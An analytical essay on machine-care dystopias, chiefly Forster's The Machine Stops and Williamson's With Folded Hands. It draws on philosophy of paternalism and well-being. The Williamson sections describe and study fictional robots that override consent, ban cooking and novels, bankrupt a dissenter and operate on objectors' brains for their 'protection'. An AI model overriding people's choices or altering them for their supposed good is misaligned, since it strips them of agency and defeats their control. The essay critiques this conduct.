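# Total machine care as dystopia: The Machine Stops, With Folded Hands and WALL-E

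## What total machine care means, and two explanations of why stories fear it

Under total machine care, machines meet all or nearly all of people's needs, and people do little or nothing for themselves or each other. Writers have imagined it many times since the early twentieth century, mostly as a horror, even when the machines are gentle and nobody goes hungry.

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small room where the Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation. When the Machine begins to fail, they don't know how to live without it. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer free service under a Prime Directive to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. They take over every job, forbid every risk, and operate on the brains of people who keep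 objecting. In Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008), a starship's automated systems do so much for its passengers that they have grown fat and hardly move. The passengers recover in the end, and HiLobrow's *Best 1909 Adventures (7)* (2019), a website's note on Forster's story, calls the film a "happy-ending version of the same parable".

Better-known stories about artificial servants tend to end in revolt. Isaac Asimov disliked that plot, which he named the Frankenstein complex, and wrote about robots that obey and protect people under three built-in laws. Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, compares those laws with the humanoids' Prime Directive and finds nearly the same content in both. Yet the humanoids behave very differently from Asimov's robots. They will not let the hero's wife cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, or read novels, because novels are about unhappy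 people in danger. The obvious remedy for a murderous robot is a robot whose purpose is to help, but that is already the humanoids' purpose.

Not all of these machines work exactly as their makers intended. Forster's Machine wears out. An Aberystwyth University essay on fears of technology describes the humanoids as taking their mission literally, which is partly right, since their duty to guard people overrides their duty to obey them. But neither the Machine nor the humanoids are hostile to people, and most of what goes wrong follows from the job itself.

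### The same fear in 1840

Stoddard reads the humanoids as stand-ins for the state, since they eventually run the whole economy. People feared too much care from governments long before anyone wrote about robots. Tocqueville asked what kind of oppression democratic nations had to fear in a passage of *Democracy in America* that Liberty Fund's *Tocqueville on the form of despotism the government would assume* dates to 1840. He expected their rulers to be guardians rather than tyrants.

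Tocqueville thought the words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not suit the power he had in mind. He described a multitude of equal people who chase small pleasures, each living apart and unconcerned with the fate of the rest. A single power, "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild", stands above them, looks after their security, supplies their necessities and manages their main concerns. Tocqueville says it would be like a parent if it prepared people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them in "perpetual childhood".

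Tocqueville also explains how this happens. People rarely have to obey in great matters, and few are affected, so most of the will stays intact. Interference in small matters affects everybody every day but is never bad enough to provoke resistance, so people gradually stop using their will. He was therefore inclined to think freedom more necessary in small things than in great ones. A ban on kitchen knives is an example of this small interference.

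Letting people choose their guardian doesn't end their dependence on it. In Tocqueville's account, citizens who elect their government shake off their dependence just long enough to pick a master, then return to it. He grants that this is far better than a master nobody picked. But he expects people who have lost the habit of running their own affairs to choose badly, so their consent becomes a weaker justification for the arrangement the longer it lasts.

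These are all predictions, and he offers no measurements to support them. He thought a democratic government had to be active and powerful. His remedy was to hand part of its work to local bodies and associations of private citizens, which would leave people with something to do.

### Agency, paternalism and adaptive preference

Tocqueville runs several complaints together, and so do the stories. Three terms help to pull them apart.

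Agency is a person's ability to form aims, act on them and make a difference by acting. Philosophers often use a less demanding definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry calls the standard conception. Under this definition, which comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, a being has agency if it can act intentionally, which roughly means acting for a reason. The passengers in *WALL-E* easily meet that standard, because they want a drink, believe that a button will bring one, and press it.

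So anyone who mourns the passengers' lost agency must mean something richer. Harry Frankfurt held that persons, unlike other agents, have desires about their own desires, wanting some motives and not others to move them. Michael Bratman emphasizes the lasting policies that settle which of a person's wishes count as reasons. A passenger might lack both. She might also have both and still find that nothing she does makes a difference in the world, which is the case the clause about making a difference is meant to cover.

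Paternalism is overriding or steering a person's choices for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry proposes three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and whoever does it acts only because they believe the person will be better off. The humanoids meet all three in the kitchen. They are also what the entry calls strong paternalists, because they overrule people's ends as well as their means. A weak paternalist corrects only the means, for instance by making someone who really prefers safety to convenience wear a seatbelt.

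Steering is a harder case. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler defend "nudges", such as placing the healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, which forbid nothing and add no significant cost. A care machine could do much of its work through nudges alone, and someone could live a whole life within its defaults without ever being stopped from doing something. But if people knowingly ask for the care, the condition about consent is not met, and the arrangement is not paternalistic, however total it may be.

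It then matters a great deal whether the asking is genuine. An adaptive preference is one that a person's options have shaped, so that the person comes to want only what they can have. The standard example, in Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter he first published in 1983, is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks this only because he is sure he will never get them, yet a utilitarian who aims to satisfy wants would see no loss in keeping them from him. The foreword to Elster's book *Sour Grapes* describes the extreme case, in which wants adapt without limit. Whatever anyone does will then satisfy them, so telling someone to satisfy people's wants gives no guidance on what to do.

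The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar worry about poverty, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*. Landless labourers and overworked servants get used to their circumstances and may say they are content, so their contentment is poor evidence of how well they live. The parallel with machine care is only partial, because Sen's labourers lack necessities, while the passengers in *WALL-E* have them but know no other life. Sen's comparison of fasting with starving applies better to the passengers. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be equally undernourished, but the difference still matters because the one who is fasting could eat.

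Donald Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many preferences formed by adapting to circumstances are fully rational, and he would use the person's own appraisal to decide which are worthy. That seems right for someone who has come to accept a quiet life. But it doesn't help with people the humanoids have operated on, because the surgery also changes how they appraise their preferences.

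### Six harms, and how to separate them

The stories tend to mix six harms:

- Coercion. The machines forbid things, or make refusal ruinous. Williamson's hero declines to sign over his business to the humanoids, and they bankrupt him.
- Altered minds. The machines change what people want or remember.
- Lost capacity, or enfeeblement: skill, strength and will decay when machines do what people used to do.
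- A system that can fail, with everyone depending on it and nobody able to repair or replace it.
- Isolation from other people and from the world. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, reads Forster's tale mainly this way, as a story of technological alienation.
- Obsolescence, the condition of no longer being needed by anyone for anything, whatever one is still able to do. Williamson's title is a picture of it.

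These can occur separately. A surgeon who retires at the peak of her ability because machines operate better is obsolete but not enfeebled. People can also lose all their practical skills while still enjoying good company.

We can find out which harm makes a story horrible by using John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares cases that are alike except in one feature. We remove one harm from the story, keep everything else the same, and ask whether the result is still horrible. If Forster's Machine never stopped, there would be no catastrophe, but the woman would still be alone in her cell. If the humanoids asked before acting and accepted refusals, most of *With Folded Hands* would disappear, although the hero's business would still fail if enough of his neighbours said yes.

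Philosophers do something like this with the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imagined device that gives its user any experiences they like while they float in a tank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry assumes the machine won't break down. It then considers improving the machine by letting users make genuine choices, share one virtual world and talk to each other. These changes remove much of the isolation, but many critics of the machine still refuse to plug in.

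The method can mislead when coercion and obsolescence would each be enough to make a story horrible. Taking away coercion then changes nothing, and a hasty reader concludes that coercion never mattered. A useful second test starts from care that is competent, reversible and freely chosen, and adds the harms back one by one. Readers may also agree to assume that the system cannot fail but still expect it to, and then report their unease as an objection to idleness.

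Reversibility depends on several of the other conditions. Someone who has forgotten how to cook and knows nobody outside can leave only in principle. Asimov, whom the Aberystwyth University essay quotes at length, thought the fear of irreversible change was deeper than any other fear of technology. If he was right, giving the characters a workable way out would make these stories much less frightening.

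### The contented, idle person

If we remove everything from these stories except idleness and obsolescence, we are left with a woman who is safe, cheerful, among friends and free to leave, but has nothing to do that matters. Whether anything is wrong with her life depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers call this well-being, and they have three standard theories of it.

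Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. So someone under total machine care who enjoys herself is doing well, and quite possibly better than people who strive. In a common objection to hedonism, you choose between eighty years as a human being and a life of any length you like as a barely sentient oyster with faint pleasures. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasure by intensity and duration, so on his view the oyster's life must be better if it is long enough, yet many people say they would never choose it. Mill replied that pleasures also differ in quality, so that reading Shakespeare is better than any amount of animal pleasure. A hedonist who agrees with Mill can object to dull entertainment on the starship in WALL-E, but not to idleness itself.

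Desire theorists hold that well-being is getting what one wants. The passenger lacks nothing she wants, so a simple desire theory also counts her life as good. Adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the options they know, are a problem for this theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either. Desire theorists usually respond by asking what a person would want with full information. Even if the passenger knew all about work and struggle, she might still choose her chair. She would then resemble John Rawls's brilliant mathematician, who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Philosophers disagree about whether counting grass is then the best life for the mathematician. On the informed-desire view, a person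 also benefits only from what she actually comes to want, so pushing an unwilling passenger out of her chair does her no good by itself.

Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people apart from pleasure and satisfied desire, usually including knowledge and friendship. Some add autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, and the psychologist Martin Seligman's list for positive psychology includes accomplishment. The idle woman has friendship, and she may have autonomy if she understood what the care involved when she chose it, but she has accomplished little. Critics call such lists élitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some theorists respond with a hybrid view, in which a listed good benefits a person only if she enjoys or wants it. This view makes it harder to find fault with the idle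 woman's life, and even a theorist who finds fault with it need not conclude that anyone may interfere.

### A real value, or a need of the plot

Hedonists and desire theorists can find little wrong with this life, yet the stories present similar lives as nightmares. One explanation is that the writers have correctly seen that making one's own choices and mattering to other people are part of what makes a life good, and that comfort can't replace them. Mill thought that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". If so, machines that override people may be unable to make them better off on balance, however healthy they keep them. Readers' horror at the stories would then be evidence about what makes a life good, as philosophers hope reactions to thought experiments are.

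The other explanation is that a plot needs someone who wants something and has trouble getting it. People who already have everything give a writer little to work with, so the writer breaks the machine, introduces a rebel, or ends the story when the characters stop wanting anything. Writers and editors may also pass over stories in which nothing goes wrong. Dystopias would then be common whether or not total machine care is bad.

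Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950), gives the plot explanation a little support, though one example proves little. In the story, computers guide the world economy and quietly weaken the executives who oppose them, and Asimov presents this as a good thing. As one would expect from the plot explanation, Stoddard finds it "almost a dramatized essay rather than a story". Tocqueville is evidence against the explanation, because he drew much the same picture as Forster without needing to sustain a plot. But he was warning his readers, which gave him his own reasons to make the picture dark.

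Both explanations can be true, since plots and people may both need striving. The reasons writers keep producing a kind of story do not settle whether the story is right. The two explanations may even have a common cause, if readers follow characters who struggle because they value struggle in their own lives. But they predict different things outside fiction. If striving has real value, people who live under near-total care, or who consider it calmly in an argument with no plot, should find something missing even when the care is good, whereas that reaction should be rare outside stories if the needs of plot explain everything.

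## The Machine Stops (1909): dependence and collapse

Forster published "The Machine Stops" in the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes its world as perhaps the first dystopia created by technology. The story has three parts, and nothing goes wrong with the Machine until the last. Readers have to judge the Machine's care while it still works for most of the story, so the story is a good place to try the method of difference.

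### Vashti's room

The story opens underground, in the room of a woman named Vashti. Forster describes the room as hexagonal, "like the cell of a bee", with an armchair, a reading-desk and no window. Buttons bring her food, clothes, music, literature, a hot or cold bath, and a bed. Others connect her to her friends and to the audiences for her lectures on music history. She is about five feet tall, with a face as white as a fungus and no teeth or hair. When a bell rings, her chair carries her across the room to answer it.

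Dominic Pettman, who introduced a 2021 edition of Forster's story, compares people so attached to their machines to "overgrown babies". The comparison fits Vashti's body better than her daily life, which is busy. She knows several thousand people and is always in a hurry. She gives her son Kuno five minutes when he calls and answers most of her friends' questions with irritation. March-Russel points out that people have less time of their own as they hand more tasks to the Machine. Vashti fills her time by exchanging "ideas" with other people, mostly about things that neither side has seen.

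Vashti owns one book, the Book of the Machine, which tells her which button to press if she is cold, has indigestion or cannot think of a word. It also says that the duties of parents end at the moment of birth. She would deny having any religion, but she kisses the Book when she is alone.

Kuno lives on the other side of the earth from his mother, Vashti, and wants her to visit him in person. She thinks he looks sad on the screen but can't be sure, because the Machine doesn't transmit fine shades of expression. She opens the door to the tunnel, but it isn't quite as she remembers, and she shrinks back from what Forster calls "the terrors of direct experience". When she pleads illness, Kuno telegraphs her doctor, and an apparatus drops from the ceiling and treats her while she lies powerless.

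In the end Vashti takes the air-ship. As the passengers board, one drops his copy of the Book. The floor at home would have lifted it back to him, but here he feels the muscles of his arm and leaves the Book where it fell. Later, Vashti stumbles away from a sunbeam and the attendant puts out a hand to steady her. This outrages her, because people no longer touch one another. She looks down at the Himalayas, the Caucasus and Greece, and covers the window each time because they give her no ideas.

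### Near and far

Kuno tells Vashti that the authorities have threatened him with Homelessness, which means putting him out on the surface, where the air is supposed to kill him. Vashti is puzzled, because visiting the surface is legal for those who apply for a permit and a respirator. Kuno did not apply. He found what he calls "a way of my own", a phrase she does not understand until he repeats it, and then it shocks her. He could have made the same trip with a permit, so the Central Committee objects to his forming a plan and carrying it out himself.

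His plan began with pacing the railway platform outside his room until he was tired, which taught him again what "near" and "far" meant. A place is near if he can reach it quickly on foot, so the exit to the surface is far, although a train would take him there in thirty-eight seconds. He then searched the railway tunnels and found an opening into a ventilation shaft left over from the building of the city. He exercised daily for the climb until he could hold his pillow at arm's length for several minutes. Then he climbed the shaft in the dark and jumped for a handle that he couldn't see and that might not have been there.

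Escaping air blew Kuno out into a grassy hollow in Wessex, the old Saxon kingdom in southern England. He bled from the nose and ears, and survived by breathing the artificial air that collected in the hollow. He saw low hills that seemed alive to him. After dark the Mending Apparatus, a mass of long white worms that repairs the Machine, came up the shaft and dragged him back down. Kuno says that a woman ran to help him and that one of the worms killed her. His mother concludes that he is mad.

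### How the Machine comes to stop

The decline begins well before the Machine's first fault. By Kuno's time, officials already examine every infant at birth and destroy those who promise to be strong, reasoning that an athlete could never be happy in a room. After his escape, the authorities abolish respirators. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer reach their subject, then discover that they can compile a lecture on the sea from earlier ones. One celebrated speaker urges his audience to avoid first-hand ideas and to learn about the French Revolution through a chain of ten intermediaries.

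Next, people begin to worship the Machine openly, as many had long done in private. New editions of the Book include prayers, and anyone who rejects the minimum creed risks Homelessness. The Central Committee announces both changes, but Forster doesn't blame it for them, because it is giving way to a pressure whose origin nobody knows.

Meanwhile, nobody in the world any longer understands the Machine as a whole. Its designers left full directions before they died, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion of them, and the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's.

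The first symptom is a gasping noise in the music. Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus and threatens to complain to the Central Committee, but learns that complaints reach the Central Committee through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. The Committee of the Mending Apparatus also refuses to tell her whether anyone else has complained. After a while she hears the gasps as part of the melody. People get used to mouldy fruit, stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine in the same way.

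They can't get used to going without sleep, though, and when the beds fail to appear all over the world, people protest. The Committee then confesses that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, which calms them. A lecturer reminds them how well the Apparatus has treated them and asks them to wait patiently for its recovery. The air turns foul and the light dims. Someone suggests that the inhabitants of Sumatra learn how the central power station works, although it is in France. At last the communication system fails everywhere at once, and the silence kills thousands of people who have never been without the Machine's hum. Then the light and air fail too. Vashti and Kuno find each other in the dark among the dying, just before an air-ship crashes through the city.

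*The Machine Stops* describes quite exactly how such a system fails. Each specialist knows only one part, so nobody can diagnose a fault that runs across several. People who adapt to defects stop reporting them, so the repairers lose their warnings. Adaptive preferences do more damage here than in Elster's example of the fox, where they only distort its judgment of some grapes. The office responsible for repairs is also the only one that hears complaints, and the repair equipment is part of the system it is supposed to repair. When the Machine fails, people have nowhere to go, because the authorities have abolished the respirators and killed the infants who might have grown strong enough to climb out.

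Each weakness has a remedy. A society could train some people to understand the whole Machine, pay independent inspectors, build a second power station and keep the respirators. So the story is a stronger argument against a badly run Machine than against being looked after. Forster would presumably answer that comfortable people won't bother with such precautions, since he blames the collapse on humanity's "desire for comfort". A story can't settle whether people behave that way, though researchers have since measured some loss of skill among people who use AI. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has used this part of the story as a warning.

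The argument from fragility also leaves open whether Vashti's life was good while it lasted. A hedonist could accept the whole argument and conclude only that the Machine needed better engineers.

### The quality of the care

Jonsson (2012), in *Man is the Measure*, reads the story using evolutionary psychology and asks whether Forster has attacked a straw man. The Machine's society has ended hunger and war, made people materially equal, and left them free to spend their days on culture. She suggests that some of us would enjoy Vashti's way of life.

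The Machine's service is poor even before anything breaks. Vashti finds her bed too large, but every bed in the world is the same size because offering another would have required vast alterations to the Machine. She calls the new food horrible. The Machine has assigned her son, Kuno, a room on the far side of the earth. The Committee refuses his request to be a father, while another man has to travel to Sumatra to breed. Vashti sometimes asks for euthanasia after an unsuccessful lecture, but the Machine refuses because deaths may not exceed births. The only other way to leave for good is Homelessness, which means fatal exposure to the air on the surface.

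Vashti is a poor example of a contented person with nothing to do. She asks to die after a bad lecture, so she isn't flourishing by her own standards, even though Forster says that her life went "peacefully forward". Jonsson argues that Vashti has impulses that conflict with her beliefs, such as her feeling that there was something special about each of her children, and that she cannot recognise these impulses as dissatisfaction. A desire theorist can object to much of her situation without mentioning agency, because some of her desires go unmet, such as her wish for a smaller bed.

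Vashti and the other inhabitants still have duties on the Machine. Kuno compares people to the blood corpuscles in its arteries and says it would let them die if it could work without them. Unlike the humanoids in Williamson's story, Forster's Machine can't work without people, so although its inhabitants are in some ways both overworked and helpless, somebody still has to know how to operate it.

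### The heaven of H. G. Wells

Forster later called "The Machine Stops" "a reaction to one of the earlier heavens of H.G. Wells", which helps explain why its own paradise is so shabby. The remark doesn't name the book, and Morton (1952), in *The English Utopia*, finds so many utopias among Wells's hundred or so books that he gives up on discussing them all. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Forster, E M*, Forster meant *A Modern Utopia* (1905) and its rational World State. Seamus Flaherty (2020) argues that the story answers that book at almost every level.

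If the story's target was the World State, the single size of bed and the committees that forward complaints to one another look like jokes about central planning. Human clerks could ration beds and refuse permits just as well, so a good part of the story's horror has little to do with machines.

Wells had also imagined dark futures, as a reviewer in The New York Review of Books notes. One of them, in *The Time Machine* (1895, available on Project Gutenberg), is close to Forster's. The Time Traveller arrives in the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small, soft, pretty people who do no work and live together in great decaying palaces among fruit and flowers. They run up to him with cries of astonishment, like children, and soon wander off after some other toy.

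The Traveller's first theory is that security produced the Eloi. Hardship had favoured the strong and the clever, but once civilisation removed it, the weak did as well as anyone and the strong fretted because they had nothing to do. Human energy went into art and eroticism for a time, then gave out. "Strength is the outcome of need", he decides, though he also calls need a "hateful grindstone". He warns his listeners that this theory was only half the truth, because it left out the Morlocks, a second race descended from humanity who live underground, tend the machinery, and both clothe and eat the Eloi.

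The Eloi in The Time Machine don't strictly live under machine care, but they make a useful comparison. They have the sunlight, company and touch that Vashti lacks, yet even before he learns about the Morlocks, the Traveller thinks he is looking at "the sunset of mankind". His unease therefore doesn't depend on isolation or ugliness. It may depend on the Eloi's loss of intelligence, which one could regret without minding that they have also lost their occupations.

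Wells and Forster also disagree about how comfort weakens people. In Wells, natural selection alone does it over 800,000 years. In Forster, the decline takes centuries and officials have to kill strong infants to keep it going, which suggests that comfort alone isn't enough. Kuno gets fit by exercising. Jonsson infers that the adaptation to the Machine is more cultural than biological, since the lecturers still have to warn people against looking at things for themselves. On her reading, enfeeblement in Forster is largely reversible, and for a long time most people stayed in their rooms because they didn't want to leave.

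### If the Machine never stopped

If the Mending Apparatus never wore out, the killing of infants, the threat of Homelessness and the isolation would remain. Two of Forster's complaints would remain even if officials also spared the strong infants, beds came in several sizes, families could live near each other, and anyone who went up to the surface were allowed to come back. One is about the body and the other is about first-hand knowledge.

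Forster seems to consider the harm done by dependence more serious than the Machine's breakdown. In the dark, Vashti and Kuno weep chiefly for "the sin against the body", meaning the centuries in which people let their muscles and senses waste away. Jonsson reaches a similar conclusion from the story's structure. She argues that by the time the worms have dragged Kuno home, Forster has shown the full ugliness of the society, and it matters little whether the Machine will be destroyed.

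Some later readers have responded to the story's isolation rather than its collapse. Alastair Benn, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, quotes the BBC's Will Gompertz, who in May 2020 called the story a breathtakingly accurate description of life in lockdown. The networks worked during lockdown, but Gompertz recognised the people alone in rooms, talking through screens. Other readers focus on the Machine's fragility. Benn also mentions the writer Paul Kingsnorth, who saw blocked supply chains as a first sign that "the Machine" was faltering.

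The complaint about the body is weaker than it looks. Weak arms are no handicap when the floor lifts whatever you drop, so weakness is a misfortune only if the floor may one day fail or if using one's body is good in itself. Kuno's walk is the best evidence in the story that using one's body is good in itself. It gives him a sense of space he had lacked, and he says he might have been content with that. But he walks on a railway platform inside the Machine, while the trains are running, and nobody stops him. Anyone else could have done the same, but the Machine had removed the need to walk, and with it nearly everybody's reason for trying.

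First-hand knowledge matters partly for practical reasons. According to the Book, the official exits are the only way out, and the lecturers say that nothing higher than ferns lives on the surface. If Kuno is right, both are mistaken, and nobody corrects them because people don't go and look. Jonsson aptly calls the Book an incomplete survival manual, useful until people dismiss every other source. This practical case is part of the argument from fragility, and it would be much weaker if the Machine were certain to run for ever.

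Forster also thinks that seeing the hills is better than hearing a lecture on them, whatever the practical use, and that meeting one's son is better than seeing his image. His main illustration is that Vashti can't tell from Kuno's image whether he is sad, but that may only be a fault in the equipment that a sharper picture would fix. A sharper picture still wouldn't let them touch, and when they do touch, as they die, Kuno says that they have "recaptured life". Readers who share Forster's conviction will find this moving, but he gives no argument to persuade those who don't.

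Readers' horror is also difficult to use as evidence here. Jonsson shows how carefully Forster creates it, putting the windowless cell, the cold colours and the fungus-white face all on the first page. Wells does not describe the Eloi this way. Readers would lose some of their revulsion if Vashti had hair and her room had a window.

Jonsson also notes that static surroundings bore people in books as they do in life, and that Kuno's account brings in danger, urgency and a change of scene. Readers may side with him partly because he is the only character to whom anything happens, as the plot explanation would predict. But Jonsson traces the boredom to an evolved human delight in changing patterns. If she is right, a person in Vashti's room would be bored for the same reason as the reader.

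### Alfred's hills

Early critics thought little of the story. Benn quotes K. W. Gransden, who in 1962 called it "the longest and most tedious" of Forster's stories, and Alan Wilde, who in 1965 found it too schematic and didactic. Jonsson takes it more seriously, but she thinks Forster misunderstood the catastrophe he imagined.

Forster blames the collapse on people's dependence on tools. At the end of the story, his narrator compares technology to a garment, harmless as long as man could take it off at will. Jonsson replies that human beings have never been able to take it off. Since at least the control of fire, they have relied on techniques that no single generation could invent, and even Robinson Crusoe began with what he could fetch from the wreck. In her view, the Machine's people went wrong by fitting themselves to a narrow, inflexible niche and shutting out the larger environment,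 so they could not respond when it changed. She concludes that people should adapt technology to human needs in a changing world, and that giving it up would not help.

This account explains the collapse better than Forster's, because it shows why a society could depend heavily on machines and still survive. It is less convincing about why life under the Machine is bad. Jonsson thinks the Machine suppresses needs that evolution gave us, such as attachment to one's children and physical contact. That may well be why readers recoil, but an evolved impulse isn't always worth keeping. Wells's Traveller includes fierce jealousy among the emotions that danger once made useful, and few people would want to keep it.

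Kuno's only remedy is to tell people that he has seen the hills of Wessex as King Alfred saw them when he defeated the Danes. Benn writes in Engelsberg Ideas that this vision is "less suggestive to us" than the Machine is, and most modern readers probably agree. The vision is also very personal. The Los Angeles Times' *A great author foresaw our discontent with the 'Internet of Things'* (2015) quotes the physicist Sidney Perkowitz, who says that Forster feared machines would crush "such a soul as mine". Forster loved the English countryside and grieved over what the twentieth century did to it, so he had good reason to want the hills back, but someone who has never cared for hills may not share that reason.

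Seegert (2010), in *Technology and the Fleshly Interface in Forster's "The Machine Stops"*, asks whether it is right to equate nakedness with freedom from technology. Kuno's account of his escape partly supports this doubt. He wanted to go out naked, but he climbed the shaft in hygienic clothes, with a respirator and food tablets, and thought this better than not going at all.

Mitrulescu (2026), in *Against the Machine*, reads the Machine as a symbol of the kind of reasoning that justifies exploiting both nature and women, and the collapse as a lesson in ecological limits. Forster does mention forests felled for newspaper pulp, and he says in one sentence that humanity had exploited nature's riches too far. But the breakdown he describes in detail is a failure of repair, and he never mentions a shortage of anything.

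Forster is even vaguer about the people on the surface. Kuno says he has spoken to them and they are hiding in the mist and the ferns until the Machine's civilisation ends. Vashti fears that some fool will restart the Machine tomorrow. Kuno replies that this will never happen, because humanity has learnt its lesson. Forster doesn't say how the survivors feed themselves or keep warm, and hardship might make some of them want a machine.

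## With Folded Hands and its sequel (1947–1949): protection that overrides consent

The people in Forster's story become dependent on the Machine over centuries, and Forster barely describes how this began. Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* is mostly about how such dependence begins. It appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, under a line to the effect that it was good to serve and obey mankind, but "to protect—was to destroy!" Williamson's humanoids never wear out and don't need people to run them, so readers can't blame the horror on a breakdown.

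### How the humanoids take over

Underhill, the hero, sells androids, big, clumsy household robots, in the small town of Two Rivers. His business is failing and he owes the bank money. Walking home one afternoon, he comes across a building that wasn't there the week before. A small black humanoid greets him by name and offers a free trial. It says humanoids have ended human unhappiness on many other planets, and gives him a booklet of before-and-after pictures. In one pair, a woman stoops over a stove, then lounges while a humanoid kneels to serve her. The humanoid then tells him, just as politely, that it is time to discuss closing his business.

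Another humanoid is waiting at Underhill's desk the next morning with a document that would assign his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. The humanoid calls this "merely a legal formality". Underhill says he would rather run his own business, support his family and take care of himself. The humanoid answers that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, because people no longer need to care for themselves. It expects the free trials to make most of the town glad to sign.

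By evening it has largely been proved right. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he needn't work any more. A customer admits that her android does everything the guarantee promised, but she wants her money back because she has seen a humanoid. The bank, which has received a very large deposit from the Institute, refuses Underhill another loan and threatens him with bankruptcy. The trucking company that delivers his stock has already signed itself over.

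Nearly all of these people are choosing freely, but each one who signs takes away a customer, a lender or a supplier from those who haven't, until Underhill no longer has the means to refuse. An ordinary competitor could also have ruined him, but he could then have looked for a job or borrowed from another bank. In Two Rivers every employer and lender is becoming part of the same organisation, and a single brain on the distant planet Wing IV controls all its humanoids. The takeover begins with something close to consent, but people who regret signing can't withdraw it because they have also given away whatever they might have used to start again.

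Driving home upset, Underhill runs a stop light. A humanoid now helping the police pulls him over and says it doesn't want to punish him, only to ask him to drive safely for now. It says driving is too dangerous for human beings, and every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that the town won't need police at all once every person is "completely supervised". When Underhill gets home, a humanoid opens his kitchen door and reaches for his hat.

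At this later stage, the humanoids ban cooking and novels and perform brain surgery on people who keep objecting. They also prevent suicide.

Underhill's wife, Aurora, has rented the apartment over the garage to a sick old man named Sledge, who turns out to have invented the humanoids. Decades earlier, on Wing IV, Sledge discovered rhodomagnetics, a fictional force associated with the metals rhodium, ruthenium and palladium. His discovery led to a war that destroyed his planet. In his grief he built the humanoids to protect people, and he designed them so that humans couldn't interfere with them and turn them into weapons. By the time he understood what they were doing, he couldn't change them either.

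Sledge has spent nearly fifty years running from the humanoids. In the garage apartment, he and Underhill build a device to send a rhodomagnetic beam at the brain on Wing IV, but it fails. The humanoids take Sledge away and operate on him, and he comes back cheerful, with no memory of what he was. On the way home, Underhill assures the humanoid with him that he is perfectly happy and that it won't have to operate on him too, and he folds his hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

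### Why "obey" gives way to "guard"

People often ask for things that could hurt them. Whenever this happens in the story, the humanoids guard them instead of obeying, although the wording of the Prime Directive does not put guarding people above obeying them.

Asimov had made that ranking explicit. His Three Laws of Robotics, first set out in the 1942 story "Runaround", forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A robot must also obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, suggests that Williamson was looking at Asimov's robots from a different angle. He may be right, since John W. Campbell, who had helped formulate the Laws, edited both writers at *Astounding*, but Williamson himself traced the story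 to other things.

Ranking safety above obedience can be sensible. Most people would want a robot to refuse to hand a knife to a murderer. But if the machine also counts every risk, however small, a person's wishes matter only when two options are exactly equally safe, which almost never happens. Underhill might still be able to make trivial choices, such as the colour of his curtains.

Asimov had noticed the difficulty too in "Little Lost Robot", which *Astounding* published four months before Williamson's story. Robots at a research base keep dragging scientists out of radiation too weak to hurt them in a short exposure, so the staff order some robots without the clause about inaction. The robots' interference is a nuisance that sets off a detective story, whereas the people of Williamson's Two Rivers have no way to order a humanoid with a clause missing.

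Whether a machine lets someone take a small risk can depend on whether it counts benefits as well as harms. As an invented example, suppose Underhill spends an evening repairing the screen on his kitchen door with a hammer and nails. He enjoys working with his hands, so the evening is worth 10 units to him, but it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury that would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 100 divided by 1,000, or 0.1. A machine that counts both benefit and harm scores the repair at 10 − 0.1 = +9.9 and lets him work. A machine that counts only harm scores the repair at −0.1 and sitting in a chair at 0, so it takes away the hammer.

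The harm-only machine will forbid carpentry even if the risk falls to one in a million, because the score is then −0.0001, which is still less than 0. Making the work more enjoyable doesn't help either, because the machine doesn't count the carpenter's enjoyment. A machine that did count it would still forbid the work if it weighted each unit of harm more than a hundred times as heavily as a unit of enjoyment.

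If the machine ignored any risk below some threshold, its decision could depend on the period it considered. A single evening of carpentry would probably pass. But if Underhill works 300 evenings a year, he has about a 26 per cent chance of hurting himself at least once, and a guardian that plans by the year might well ban the hobby. Weighing benefit against harm gives the same answer for an evening or a year, since the year of carpentry is worth 3,000 units and the expected harm from injuries is 30.

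The example assumes that somebody knows the evening is worth 10. Underhill is the obvious person to ask. A machine that asked him, believed him and included his answer in the sum would again give his wishes some weight, even in matters of safety. The humanoids do ask people whether they are happy, but they don't let the answer change the rule.

### Changing the person

The humanoids tell Underhill that they exist to increase people's happiness as well as their safety, but their bans make people miserable. This gives them a reason to operate on unhappy people, which they would not have if their only purpose were to prevent injuries.

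Suppose losing his carpentry causes Underhill 5 units of frustration. A machine that counts frustration as a harm should then let him work, because the expected loss from working is only 0.1. Counting frustration would solve the problem if the machine could only permit or forbid the work, but it can also forbid the work and change Underhill so that he doesn't mind.

The table assumes that the operation is safe and leaves him as content as an evening's carpentry would have done.

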